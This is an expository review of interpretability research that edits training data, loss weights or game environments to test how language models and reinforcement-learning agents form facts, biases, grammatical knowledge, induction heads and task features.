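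Nadkarni and colleagues first studied facts such as "The capital city of Greece is Athens". They counted a fact as learned at the first checkpoint where the model picked the right answer from a list, provided it kept doing so until a set later checkpoint. They tested the hypothesis that models learn a fact from documents that mention both its subject and its object. They replaced all such documents in the 500 steps before the smaller model learned the facts, or the 150 steps before the larger one did, with unrelated documents from the next stretch of training. More than 96% of the replacements had exactly the same number of tokens as the originals. They did this at two points in each model's training, with five runs per condition.

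The edit changed between 0.5% and 4.7% of the documents. The models learned fewer of the targeted facts, but their accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above that of a baseline that always picks the most common answer for the type of fact. If the edited documents had been the only source of the facts, accuracy should have fallen to the baseline. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that the models may also have learned from earlier documents, or from several documents that each supplied part of the connection.

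Replacing every document that mentioned either the subject or the object suppressed learning completely, but it meant replacing 17.3% to 43.7% of the documents and, in two of the four cases, more than half of the tokens. A model can hardly learn how Greece and Athens are related from a stretch of training text that mentions neither, so the result doesn't show which documents mattered. General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, because accuracy on the control items (all the other facts) barely changed. However, many control items must have been facts the models hadn't yet learned, so accuracy had less room to drop.

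The opposite edit took documents that mention both a fact's subject and its object from the next stretch of training and moved them earlier. The models then learned more of the facts early, but not all of them.

### How much identical reruns differ

Repeating the training from the same checkpoint on identical text gave different results, which Nadkarni and colleagues attribute to splitting the training across many processors. This variation is clearest in another of their studies, for which they selected multiple-choice questions that the 7-billion-parameter model had just learned to answer. Its accuracy on these questions was therefore 100% by definition, but reruns on the same text scored 78% to 85%. Without those reruns, the drop would have looked like an effect of the edit.

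Because many of these questions don't contain a pair of names to search for, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the 1,000 documents that a search method ranked as most relevant to each question. Accuracy fell by 13 to 42 points with keyword search, depending on the model and the set of questions, and by 4 to 30 points with a method that compares numerical representations of meaning. Keyword search found more documents that GPT-5 judged relevant, which may explain its larger effect.

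*Learned, Then Lost* (2026) describes a way to eliminate the noise between reruns. Pairs of runs had identical weights at step 199, which the researchers verified on two machines, and training was deterministic afterwards. The runs differed only in a single passage of 194 tokens, so any later difference in their weights must come from that passage. But the same passage might have a different effect with another seed, so experiments still need several seeds.

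### Swapping pronouns

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, repeated the end of pretraining on edited text to study gender bias. For four Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they repeated the last 7% of training with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. For one model, they also repeated the last 21%.

Biderman and colleagues tested the models on WinoBias, a set of sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun, and measured how often each model preferred the stereotyped pronoun. All the edited models preferred it less often, and the largest went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. A second test also showed less bias, but its scores fluctuated during training, and they leave open whether the test is reliable.

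This edit made feminine pronouns more common throughout the text, and the answers in the WinoBias test were pronouns. Part of the change might therefore reflect a general preference for "she" rather than a weaker association between pronouns and occupations.

Nadkarni and colleagues made a narrower edit to OLMo 2's training text, swapping pronouns only in documents that mention an occupation for which the model had shown bias. They ran separate experiments for occupations stereotyped as male and as female. Their test also required the model to name an occupation instead of a pronoun, such as who "she" is in "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design."

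They measured bias as the difference in accuracy between sentences with the stereotyped pronoun and the same sentences with the other pronoun. Bias fell in both models and for both groups of occupations, although the edit changed at most 0.7% of the tokens. Each experiment covered only 18 to 91 pairs of sentences, with three runs per condition.

### Removing a grammatical construction

When researchers train a model from scratch, they can remove something from all of its training text. Misra and Mahowald (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* with phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are unusual because "a" normally doesn't go with a plural noun. Such phrases occurred in only 2,448 of the 11.5 million utterances in their corpus of about 100 million words.

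A model passed a test item if it rated the correct phrase above all four corrupted versions, such as one with the adjective and the number swapped. Guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time. Models trained on the full corpus scored about 70%, and models trained without the construction still scored 47%, averaged over three seeds.

The search for these phrases might have missed some. Misra and Mahowald therefore trained other models on text in which they had replaced 300 of the phrases with versions in a wrong word order, to imitate a few hundred undetected examples. The results barely changed, so missed examples probably don't explain the 47%.

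They then looked for other text from which the models had learned the rare construction. Along with the construction itself, they removed phrases like "a few days" and sentences like "Five miles is a long way to go", which also treat a plural quantity as a single thing. This made the rare construction 36.5% less likely on average. As a control, they removed a large amount of text but kept the related constructions, and the models did almost as well as those that lacked only the rare construction. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days" also had almost no effect, although these look the most similar to the rare construction.

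In *Filtered Corpus Training Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to many constructions. They made 15 versions of a Wikipedia corpus, each with a particular kind of sentence removed. One filter removed sentences whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, as in "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". A model could still learn from other sentences that the verb agrees with "sketch" and not with "lights". The filters removed between 0.01% and 18.5% of the sentences, but had little effect on the grammatical judgements of either transformers or LSTMs, an older type of network.

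Models may learn form better than meaning from indirect evidence. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) reports that models trained on a similarly small corpus were sensitive to the grammatical form of "let alone" but not to its meaning. Their accuracy on meaning was 4.9%, while full understanding would give nearly 100%.

Edits can also separate causes that occur together in ordinary text. English speakers reject "One hour was lasted by the meeting", perhaps because they often hear "last" in active sentences but never in passive ones, or perhaps because the meeting doesn't affect the hour. Verbs that describe no effect on anything are also rare in the passive, so the two explanations are hard to separate by observation alone.

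Leong and Linzen (2026), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, varied the frequency and meaning of verbs separately. They removed passive sentences containing a verb that normally allows the passive. They also took a verb that resists the passive and gave it the subjects and objects of a verb that allows it. Finally, they added an invented verb, only in active sentences, and varied how often it appeared and in what contexts. Frequency and meaning each affected the models' acceptability scores for verbs in the passive. They found no interaction between the two, and neither alone explained the whole difference between verbs.

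### Adding examples

Besides removing examples to test whether a model needs them, researchers can add examples to test whether it performed poorly because it had seen too few. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, trained GPT-2 Small on 100 million tokens of web text and picked the nine BLiMP tests on which it did worst, all below the 50% expected from guessing. For each test, they trained a new model after replacing 1% of the text with synthetic documents, written by another language model, that contained about 3,000 sentences illustrating the rule being tested. As a control, they trained a model with 1% random synthetic text.

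| Acceptable sentence in the test | Web text only | With random synthetic text | With targeted synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only those doctors who Karla respects ever …" | 20.9% | 17.0% | 69.4% |
| "It's herself who Karen criticized" | 37.2% | 44.7% | 78.9% |
| "Should I ever join?" | 30.8% | 25.2% | 44.2% |
| "A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves" | 49.0% | 50.4% | 46.0% |

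Accuracy improved on eight of the nine tests. On the one about Karen, the small model beat Llama-3 70B, which scored 49.6% despite having trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Even about 30 example sentences were enough to raise the small model's score to 72.3%. Accuracy did not improve on the test about the actresses, where the model has to link "themselves" to a distant noun and ignore a closer one. Renduchintala and Bhatia suggest that learning this may take many more examples.

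The control matters because random synthetic text changed some scores by about 10 points in either direction. The main results don't include variation between seeds, so the smaller improvements are uncertain, though the largest are probably too big to be noise.

### Looking inside the retrained models

The experiments on facts, pronouns and grammar measured only the models' answers. They can support the claim that phrases like "a few days" help a model learn "a beautiful five days", but not a claim about which circuits process these phrases. The model might use the same circuit for both, or it might use two circuits and learn the second more easily once it has the first.

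*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) tests for shared mechanisms without changing the training text. The researchers searched trained Pythia models for activity patterns that mattered in some constructions, then checked whether patching the same patterns also worked in others. Editing the training text could complement this test, because if two constructions share a mechanism, removing one from the text should weaken or delay the mechanism as measured on the other.

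Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, did measure internals, but without editing the text. They studied types of fact, such as which instrument a musician plays, and approximated the model's computation for each type with a single linear formula:

o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the activity that represents the subject in a middle layer, o is the activity from which the model produces its answer, and W and b are the same for every musician. The researchers tested the formula by using it to edit the subject's activity, for example to make the model answer that Miles Davis played the guitar. The success rate of these edits had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subjects and objects appeared together in the training text. The edits nearly always succeeded once subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times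 on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B, however early in training this happened.

These edits to activity are interventions, but the link with frequency is only a correlation. Common types of fact, such as a country's largest city, may differ from rare ones, such as a star's constellation, in ways other than frequency. Researchers could test the thresholds by adding documents about a rare type of fact until it crosses one. Nadkarni and colleagues moved such documents to earlier stretches of training, but they measured only the model's answers.

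Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, both edited the pretraining text and examined the model's internal representations. They expected a network to represent a rare feature along a direction that overlaps with those of other features, and the overlap to shrink as the feature becomes more common. In a tiny transformer with 12 features and four dimensions to represent them, the overlap did shrink as they added examples of the rare features.

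They then trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on ordinary web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum with a lot of toxic content. When 4chan made up 25% of the text, probes on the attention heads recognised toxic sentences slightly better, by about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points on average, and more heads had especially accurate probes. Shifting the activity of the 30 best heads away from toxicity also worked better in models trained on more 4chan text, up to a point.

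The statistical test compared the heads of two networks, but heads in the same network aren't independent, and Li and colleagues trained only two seeds for each mixture. The number of heads therefore makes the evidence for a difference between the two kinds of training look stronger than it is. The models trained on 4chan were also trained on more text in total. Training comparison models with the same amount of harmless forum text in place of the 4chan text would show whether the toxicity mattered or just the extra text and informal language.

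Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, tested a more precise formation claim. Language models represent the months of the year as points arranged in a circle. Karkada and colleagues explain this by how often words appear near each other, which they describe with a table of numbers for pairs of words:

M(i, j) ≈ log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

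P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j appear together, and P(i) and P(j) are their individual probabilities. M is positive for words that appear together more often than chance would predict. Simple word-embedding models, which produce word vectors, learn the strongest patterns in this table. For months, M depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. Each month's row is then the previous month's row shifted by one place, and the patterns in such a table are sine and cosine waves. The strongest pair of waves completes one cycle per year, which gives month m the coordinates

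cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12)

The points that represent the months form a circle. Removing every sentence that names two months from the training text did not eliminate the circle in word-embedding models of moderate dimension, so it doesn't depend on months appearing together. Karkada and colleagues explain that the time of year also affects the use of many other words. "Snow", for instance, would appear more often near "January" than near "July", and such differences are enough to place the months relative to each other. A stronger test would also shuffle the months among sentences with seasonal words, which their theory implies should break up the circle.

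Here, researchers used a theory to choose which sentences to change. Without one, researchers can select training examples by their estimated influence on a circuit, as *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) proposes.

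## Choosing data edits from measurements of a circuit

Most training edits start with a guess about which property of the data matters. Researchers can also start from a part of the model they have already identified, such as an induction head, and calculate which training text should strengthen or weaken it. They can estimate how each training example affects that part, or measure how it responds to small shifts in the data and then work out which shift should produce the response they want. Either calculation gives only a prediction, which researchers test by training again on the edited data.

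### Influence on one attention head

An influence function estimates how a measured quantity would change if one training example counted slightly more. Suppose a network has a single parameter θ, and training has settled at a minimum of the training loss. Giving one example a small extra weight ε moves that minimum by −εg/H, where g is the slope of the example's loss and H is the curvature of the training loss. If g is 2 and H is 4, θ moves by −0.5ε. If the measured quantity falls by 3 for each unit that θ rises, it increases by 1.5ε, so the example's influence is 1.5.

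*Mechanistic Data Attribution*, by Jianhui Chen, Yuzhang Luo and Liangming Pan, applies the same reasoning to the weights of a single component:

I(z) = −∇f(θ_c)ᵀ H_c⁻¹ ∇L(z)

z is a training example, L(z) is the loss on it, θ_c are the component's weights, and f measures how well the component does its job. Each ∇ is a list of slopes, one for each of the component's weights. The Hessian, H_c, gives the curvature of the loss for each pair of these weights, and H_c⁻¹ is its inverse. The raised T means that, after adjusting for curvature, the formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If I(z) is positive, giving z more weight should strengthen the component.

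For an induction head, f is the amount that the head itself adds to the logit of the token to be copied, in sequences that repeat a random block of tokens. Chen, Luo and Pan also tried a version of f that measured only the head's attention. Examples selected with this version had less effect on training, probably because it did not measure copying.

The formula rests on assumptions that neural networks don't meet. *Concept Influence* (2026) notes that influence functions typically assume the loss has a single lowest point, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) points out that the Hessians of neural networks can't be inverted. Chen, Luo and Pan use an approximation that can be inverted, but they apply it while the head is still forming, before training has settled. They also acknowledge that the formula leaves out indirect effects. For example, text that improves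 a previous-token head will also help the induction head that depends on it, but the text's score for the induction head doesn't include this. The scores are best treated as a ranking to check by retraining.

### Deleting and duplicating influential text

Chen, Luo and Pan used measurements of a circuit to choose data edits for four Pythia models of 14 million to 160 million parameters. For each model, they scored every training sample from the period in which the strongest induction head formed. In the smallest model, this period covered steps 1,000 to 1,999 and about a million samples. They then repeated this part of each model's training, either leaving out roughly the highest-scoring tenth of the samples or adding a second copy of each. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of random samples.

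Deleting the influential samples delayed or weakened the induction heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Random edits had no such effect. The method worked for previous-token heads too. But all versions of a model eventually reached similar scores. In one test, the induction score kept rising even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples.

The influential samples therefore affect how fast the heads form, but the experiment doesn't show that these samples are necessary, because the other nine tenths of the text still contained plenty of repetition.

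Many of the top samples were highly repetitive text, such as XML files, LaTeX, computer code and meaningless strings of the same few repeated characters. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) and other work had already linked induction heads to repeated pairs of tokens, so the influence scores might simply have measured repetition. To check, Chen, Luo and Pan inserted other text that matched the selected samples in its repeated pairs and triples of tokens, its subject area and its unpredictability. This text had a weaker effect than the selected samples, so short repetitions apparently don't explain the whole effect. It is unclear what else the selected samples have in common.

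They also tried to separate the structure of the samples from their content. A language model extracted about 900 patterns from the 2,000 highest-scoring samples of the smallest Pythia model and wrote programs to generate new text with the same patterns. Inserting this text raised the induction score at the end of the period by 10% to 16% in all four models. In the largest model, the score rose from 0.508 to 0.558 with these patterns, but only to 0.521 with patterns from its own samples. These results support the claim that repeated structure speeds up the heads' development, because the new text shares little else with the original samples. However, the comparison was with ordinary training, and equally artificial text without the repetition would be a better control.

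The largest model also adapted to the edits in a way the smallest did not. In the 14-million-parameter model, the heads mostly changed in the same direction and by no more than about 0.1. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads became weaker while others became stronger. One head's score fell by 0.26, so tracking only that head would have made the mechanism seem lost.

### Whether the heads cause in-context learning

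Deleting the influential samples also made in-context learning worse, and duplicating them improved it. Chen, Luo and Pan measured in-context learning much as Olsson and colleagues did, by how far the loss falls later in a text. They call the result direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but add that hidden confounders remain possible.

The edits caused both changes, but the heads explain the change in in-context learning only if the exclusion restriction holds, meaning that the text affects in-context learning only through the heads. Repetitive text could easily have other effects. For instance, an XML file may also teach a model to track which tags are open, which also makes later tokens easier to predict.

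Ablating the induction heads in both edited and unedited models could test for such effects. Chen, Luo and Pan ablated the head they were studying, but measured only how much this reduced copying in artificial sequences. Researchers could also intervene on the heads during training without changing the text, for example by clamping them as Singh and colleagues did.

Copying also confounds the measure of in-context learning. Later tokens are easier to predict partly because they repeat earlier ones, so a model that gets better at copying automatically scores better. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*) separated copying from other in-context learning by leaving copyable tokens out of the loss. After 5,000 steps, an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 13.3% for a model trained this way. A control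 model trained with the same number of random tokens left out scored 93.5%, so the drop came from leaving out copyable tokens specifically.

They then tested the models on 34 tasks that require a new answer. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", for example, the model should continue with "Cairo". Each prompt contained five examples. Sometimes one of these happened to contain the right answer, so they also ran a version in which none did.

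| | Ordinary training | Copyable tokens left out of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that ever had a prefix-matching score above 0.8 | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Average accuracy, ordinary prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Average accuracy, answer never in the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The model with few induction heads learned these tasks about as well as the ordinary one, and at about the same time. It did much worse on the usual loss-based measure of in-context learning, but not when Şahin and colleagues restricted that measure to tokens that can't be copied. The ordinary model's sudden improvement also disappeared under this restriction. The parallel change in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* therefore probably reflects mostly copying, which induction heads do by definition.

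Leaving these tokens out removes the reward for copying and also penalizes it, because wherever an earlier token recurs among the tokens that still count, the one that followed it before is the wrong prediction. The model therefore learns to avoid copying, and six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores made the token they attended to less likely. This may explain the model's lead in the last row of the table, where copying an answer from the examples is always a mistake. The main comparison used one seed per condition, but two further seeds and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

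In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) made the opposite edit. They trained models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with snippets in which 20 random tokens appear twice. At first, a snippet preceded half of the text samples, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end of training. Induction heads became more active, but in-context learning did not consistently improve. The largest models averaged 24.3 on standard benchmarks with the best mixture and 24.2 with ordinary text alone, and ordinary text alone did best on a second set of tasks. All models had the same amount of training, so those given snippets saw less ordinary text, which may have offset a small benefit.

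Sabry and Belz also ablated the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. This reduced performance more than ablating random heads, and the models trained only on ordinary text had the largest relative drop. Training on the snippets seems to have spread induction over more heads, so the model depended less on each one. As another control, they trained models on snippets whose second half was in reverse order. Very few heads developed for reversed copying, so a model doesn't necessarily form a dedicated component for every pattern added to its training data.

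Changing the architecture can also reduce the number of induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models with an added component for copying. In one test, they had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and copied better. This fits the idea that induction heads form because training rewards copying, since fewer formed when another component could copy. It also means that good copying is not evidence of many induction heads.

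Ablations of existing models also give mixed results. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), ablating the single strongest induction head significantly reduced in-context copying in three small models, but the effect was weak or absent in the GPT-2 models. Ablating the MLP in the same layer had at least as large an effect. Induction heads clearly help models predict text by copying it, but neither the training edits nor the ablations show that models need them to learn other kinds of tasks from examples.

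### How a part responds to a shift in the data

Influence functions start from a single best setting of the weights. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, instead consider many settings close to the trained network's and give more weight to those with a low loss. They define the susceptibility as

χ = (1 / nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/dh, at h = 0

Here h is the share of the training data that comes from a different source, such as computer code. φ is any quantity that depends on the weights, and ⟨φ⟩ is its average over nearby settings of the weights. The number of training examples is n, and β controls how strongly the average favours settings with low loss. The susceptibility is therefore the rate at which the average of φ starts to change as data from the new source is added.

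Researchers can estimate this without retraining, because Baker and colleagues prove that

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

where ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if two quantities tend to rise and fall together. They make many small random changes to the trained weights and record φ and ΔL each time. Influence functions of a similar kind are a special case, in which φ is the loss on a test example and the new data is a single training example.

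To study an attention head, they vary only that head's weights, and φ is the resulting increase in the model's overall loss. The new data can be a single token in its context, such as the second "sat" in "The cat sat on the mat. The cat sat". If weight changes that raise the overall loss raise the loss on this token even more, the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative, which suggests that the head helps predict the token. A positive susceptibility suggests that the head makes the token harder to predict.

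Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for many tokens and all 16 heads of a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and no MLP layers. They looked for the main patterns in the resulting table. The strongest pattern in each layer accounted for more than 95% of the variance and seemed to reflect where words begin and end. The second strongest accounted for only 1.83% in the first layer and 0.39% in the second, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from the others. It also separated repeated sequences from word endings in the text. The heads divided the same way in all four seeds.

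In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) used susceptibilities to sort tokens in Pythia-14M into 510 groups, such as exponents in formulas and commas in lists of email addresses. Half of the groups matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in Pythia-70M, and the groups remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The groups are therefore less likely to be specific to one method or one small network. But neither study changed the training data, so neither tested whether susceptibilities predict the effects of retraining.

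### Working back from the response to the edit

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, ran that test. They start from the approximation

dμ = χ dh

where dh lists small changes in the weight of different pieces of training data, dμ lists the resulting changes in the network's internal measurements, and χ is now a table of susceptibilities with one row per measurement and one column per piece of data. To find the edit that produces a desired change, they invert the relationship:

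dh = χ⁺ dμ

The table usually has no ordinary inverse, because many edits can have the same effect. The pseudoinverse, χ⁺, gives the smallest of these edits. Suppose there is one measurement and two kinds of text, with susceptibilities of 3 and 4, and the researchers want to raise the measurement by 5. The formula gives weight changes of 0.6 and 0.8, since 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Changing only the first kind of text would also work, but its weight would have to rise by about 1.67. If both susceptibilities were zero, no change of weights would raise the measurement.

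For the induction circuit, Wang and Murfet chose the second pattern from the earlier study as the target. According to the formula, the tokens to reweight are those most strongly associated with that pattern, and most of them continue a repeated sequence. Wang and Murfet trained 3-million-parameter models with the loss on these tokens multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4, using four seeds for each setting.

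A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. With weights of 2 and 4, the heads formed sooner and reached higher prefix-matching scores. Models with normal weights typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. Previous-token heads changed in a similar way.

This edit had a more lasting effect than the deletions in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, where the heads eventually caught up, probably because it removed the reward for nearly all strongly repetitive tokens rather than for a tenth of the samples. The edit also had side effects. Models trained with a weight of 0 had the highest loss on ordinary text and responded somewhat differently to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words.

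The experiment is good evidence that repeated sequences help induction heads to form, but weaker evidence that the calculation is useful. A researcher who had read the definition of an induction head would have picked most of the same tokens by hand. Şahin and colleagues did pick such tokens with a simple rule, and they also got far fewer induction heads, in much larger models. To show that susceptibilities improve on the simple rule, researchers would have to compare both selections, and an equal number of random tokens, in the same model. The test also differed from the measurement, because Wang and Murfet measured how a finished circuit responds to a very small shift in the data, then made a large change from the first step of training, before the circuit existed.

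### Two rules for brackets

The second experiment is harder to predict by common sense. A small transformer reads a sequence of up to 40 brackets and decides whether they are correctly nested, as in (()()). The training data leaves out sequences such as ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network can therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets. To find out which rule it has learned, it is tested on the omitted sequences. A network that checks nesting rejects them and scores close to 1, while a network that counts accepts them and scores close to 0.

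To predict which rule a network will learn, Wang and Murfet use the local learning coefficient, λ. This measures how precisely the weights must be set for a solution to keep its low loss. If λ is low, many changes to the weights hardly matter. For two solutions A and B, an idealised Bayesian learner prefers A with odds given approximately by

ln(odds) ≈ n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) ln n

where n is the number of training examples and L is the loss. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so the first term vanishes and the learner prefers the rule with the lower λ. With 200,000 examples, a difference of only 0.1 in λ gives odds of about 3.4 to 1. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that ordinary training might not behave like this learner.

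They looked for training sequences that change λ more for one rule than for the other. They measured susceptibilities for 1,024 sequences in three networks that checked nesting and three that counted, selected the sequences with the largest differences between the two groups, and generated thousands more like them. One kind, which they called "almost nested", is a correct sequence followed by two extra closing brackets. Adding these should raise λ for the nesting rule and so favour counting. The "almost equal" kind has two more brackets of one type than of the other, and has more brackets closed than opened for at least half of its length. Adding these should raise λ for the counting rule and so favour nesting. Both rules reject all of the added sequences, so the correct answers don't favour either rule.

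They checked the effect on λ in 15 existing networks, then trained 100 new networks on each dataset, using ten seeds and ten orders of the data.

| Training data | Expected effect on λ | Measured effect on λ | Mean test accuracy of new networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| With more "almost nested" sequences | Higher for nesting | Higher for nesting, about the same for counting | 0.004 |
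| With more "almost equal" sequences | Higher for counting | Lower for both, especially nesting | 0.497 |

The first edit worked as predicted at both stages, and all 100 networks learned to count. On the original data, most networks counted and a minority checked nesting, so the mean of 0.310 doesn't describe a typical network. The complete disappearance of the nesting rule is therefore more striking than the difference in means suggests.

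The second edit moved the networks towards nesting, as intended. The theory had predicted that it would do this by raising λ for counting, making counting a less favoured solution, but λ fell for counting and fell much further for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that their edit was too large for the linear approximation to hold.

A correct outcome reached in this way gives the theory weaker support. The prediction had two steps, from the data to λ and from λ to the rule that networks learn, and the final result can't count as a success for both if the first step fails. Average accuracy could only rise or fall, so a random guess would have had an even chance of getting the direction right. The precise prediction about λ was much harder to get right by luck, and it was wrong.

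The result still supports the second step. After the edit, λ for nesting had fallen relative to λ for counting, and more of the new networks learned nesting. Wang and Murfet had selected the sequences by the difference between the two susceptibilities, and that difference changed in the intended direction. Their method may therefore be better at predicting which rule an edit favours than how it affects each rule separately.

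A simpler explanation also fits the second result. In a correctly nested sequence, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point. Most "almost equal" sequences break this rule for much of their length, so they may teach networks to look for violations, which is a large part of checking nesting. To test this, researchers could add sequences with two extra opening brackets that never break the rule. If these favoured nesting just as much, the simpler explanation would be wrong. Neither edit had a sham version, such as adding the same number of copies of randomly chosen incorrect sequences.

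### Scale and cost

Researchers have retrained only small models to test these calculations. Chen, Luo and Pan also computed influence scores for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which took 384 GPU-hours, compared with 11.6 for the smallest Pythia model. The highest-scoring samples looked plausible and included repeated phrases, tables and fragments of web pages, but the researchers lacked the resources to retrain the model and check whether these samples mattered.

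Susceptibilities require more computation. For the induction experiment, computing them took about 500 times as much computation as training the 3-million-parameter model once. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall as models get larger, because the computation needed for training grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, while the computation needed to measure a fixed number of parts grows only in proportion to it. They also suggest training a second model to predict the susceptibilities. The estimates are also uncertain. Baker and colleagues warn that the random changes to the weights are not independent of each other and that the effect of the sampling settings is poorly understood.

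Both methods also need a part of the network that researchers have already identified and can measure. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) studies behaviour without a known circuit. It fits a simple formula that predicts from a set of features whether the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 will refuse a request, and then estimates how 200 fine-tuning examples change the formula. The formula only approximates what the network does, so an example could change the formula without changing the mechanism behind refusals.

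## Editing the environment of reinforcement-learning agents

Agents learn from an environment instead of a fixed text, and in a video game researchers can change that environment one object at a time. Editing it after training tests runtime claims by showing what the trained agent responds to. Editing it before training can test formation claims by showing how the change affects what the agent learns, but it also changes the data that the agent generates for itself.

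### Editing a game after training

People often use saliency maps to explain the choices of game-playing agents. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims based on such maps in 11 papers. Only three of the claims came with further evidence.

A well-known claim about agents that play Breakout is that they learn to aim at tunnels. In this Atari game, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and agents sometimes open a tunnel through the bricks that lets the ball reach the top layers. Saliency maps can highlight this tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at it. Atrey and colleagues tested the claim by shifting the bricks and the tunnel sideways. They edited the state of the game and not just the picture, so the agent still saw something the game could produce. An agent that aims at tunnels in general should respond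 to the tunnel wherever it is. But the tunnel stood out more on the map when it moved right and less when it moved left, and moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the saliency pattern. The agent may still aim at tunnels in some positions, but the claim that it aims at them in general is wrong.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues fixed the score, made it count down, set it to random numbers or kept resetting it to zero. The agent earned less reward, to a different degree in each case, but the maps hardly changed, so similar maps can accompany quite different behaviour. Moving the five enemies nearer to the player or further away had no significant effect on how strongly the maps highlighted any of them, although closer enemies had seemed to stand out more.

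Edits of this kind can also show which of two cues an agent follows. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) put two agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward at the end of one arm and a floor of either grass or sand. The first agent had trained only in mazes where the floor indicated which arm held the reward. The second had trained on all four combinations of floor and reward position. When the floor and reward position were paired as in the first agent's training, both agents found the reward at least 98% of the time, so watching them would not have revealed any difference. When the researchers placed the reward independently of the floor, the first agent found it only about half the time, while the second still found it more than 99% of the time. Changing the floor almost completely determined where the first agent went and had practically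 no effect on the second.

The two agents had trained in different mazes, so comparing them also tests the effect of a small change in training. The result supports the claim that the first agent learned to rely on the floor because the floor had always predicted the reward. But Déletang and colleagues wanted to show how to analyse a trained agent, so they trained only one agent of each kind and recorded only where each one went. Both networks may have represented both cues and differed only in which cue affected their actions.

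### Blinding a CoinRun agent to buzzsaws

In 2020, interpretability researchers examined the network of an agent that had played about 2 billion time steps of CoinRun on randomly generated levels. The network had five convolutional layers and no memory, so it chose each action from a single image. Since only the coin earned a reward, the value function in effect estimated the agent's chance of completing the level.

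The researchers used integrated gradients to calculate how much each channel of the third layer raised or lowered this estimate at each place in the picture. They then grouped channels whose contributions tended to occur together and looked at the parts of the game that activated each group most. This gave them a small set of features, including ones for coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

The features helped explain individual mistakes. In one level, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw until the agent was in the air and could no longer avoid it. In another, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for one time step because the coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background.

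To test the labels, the researchers edited the weights by hand so that the next layer ignored a chosen feature. If v is the feature's direction and W is the weight matrix of the next layer, the edited matrix is

W′ = W − (Wv)vᵀ / ‖v‖²

This rank-one edit subtracts whatever the next layer would have computed from activity along v and leaves the rest unchanged. Each direction nearly coincided with a single channel, so the edit was almost the same as disconnecting that channel. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by the object it ran into.

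| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit mainly increased failures of the expected kind. Blinding the agent to enemies moving left also caused more collisions with enemies moving right, possibly because enemies can turn around.

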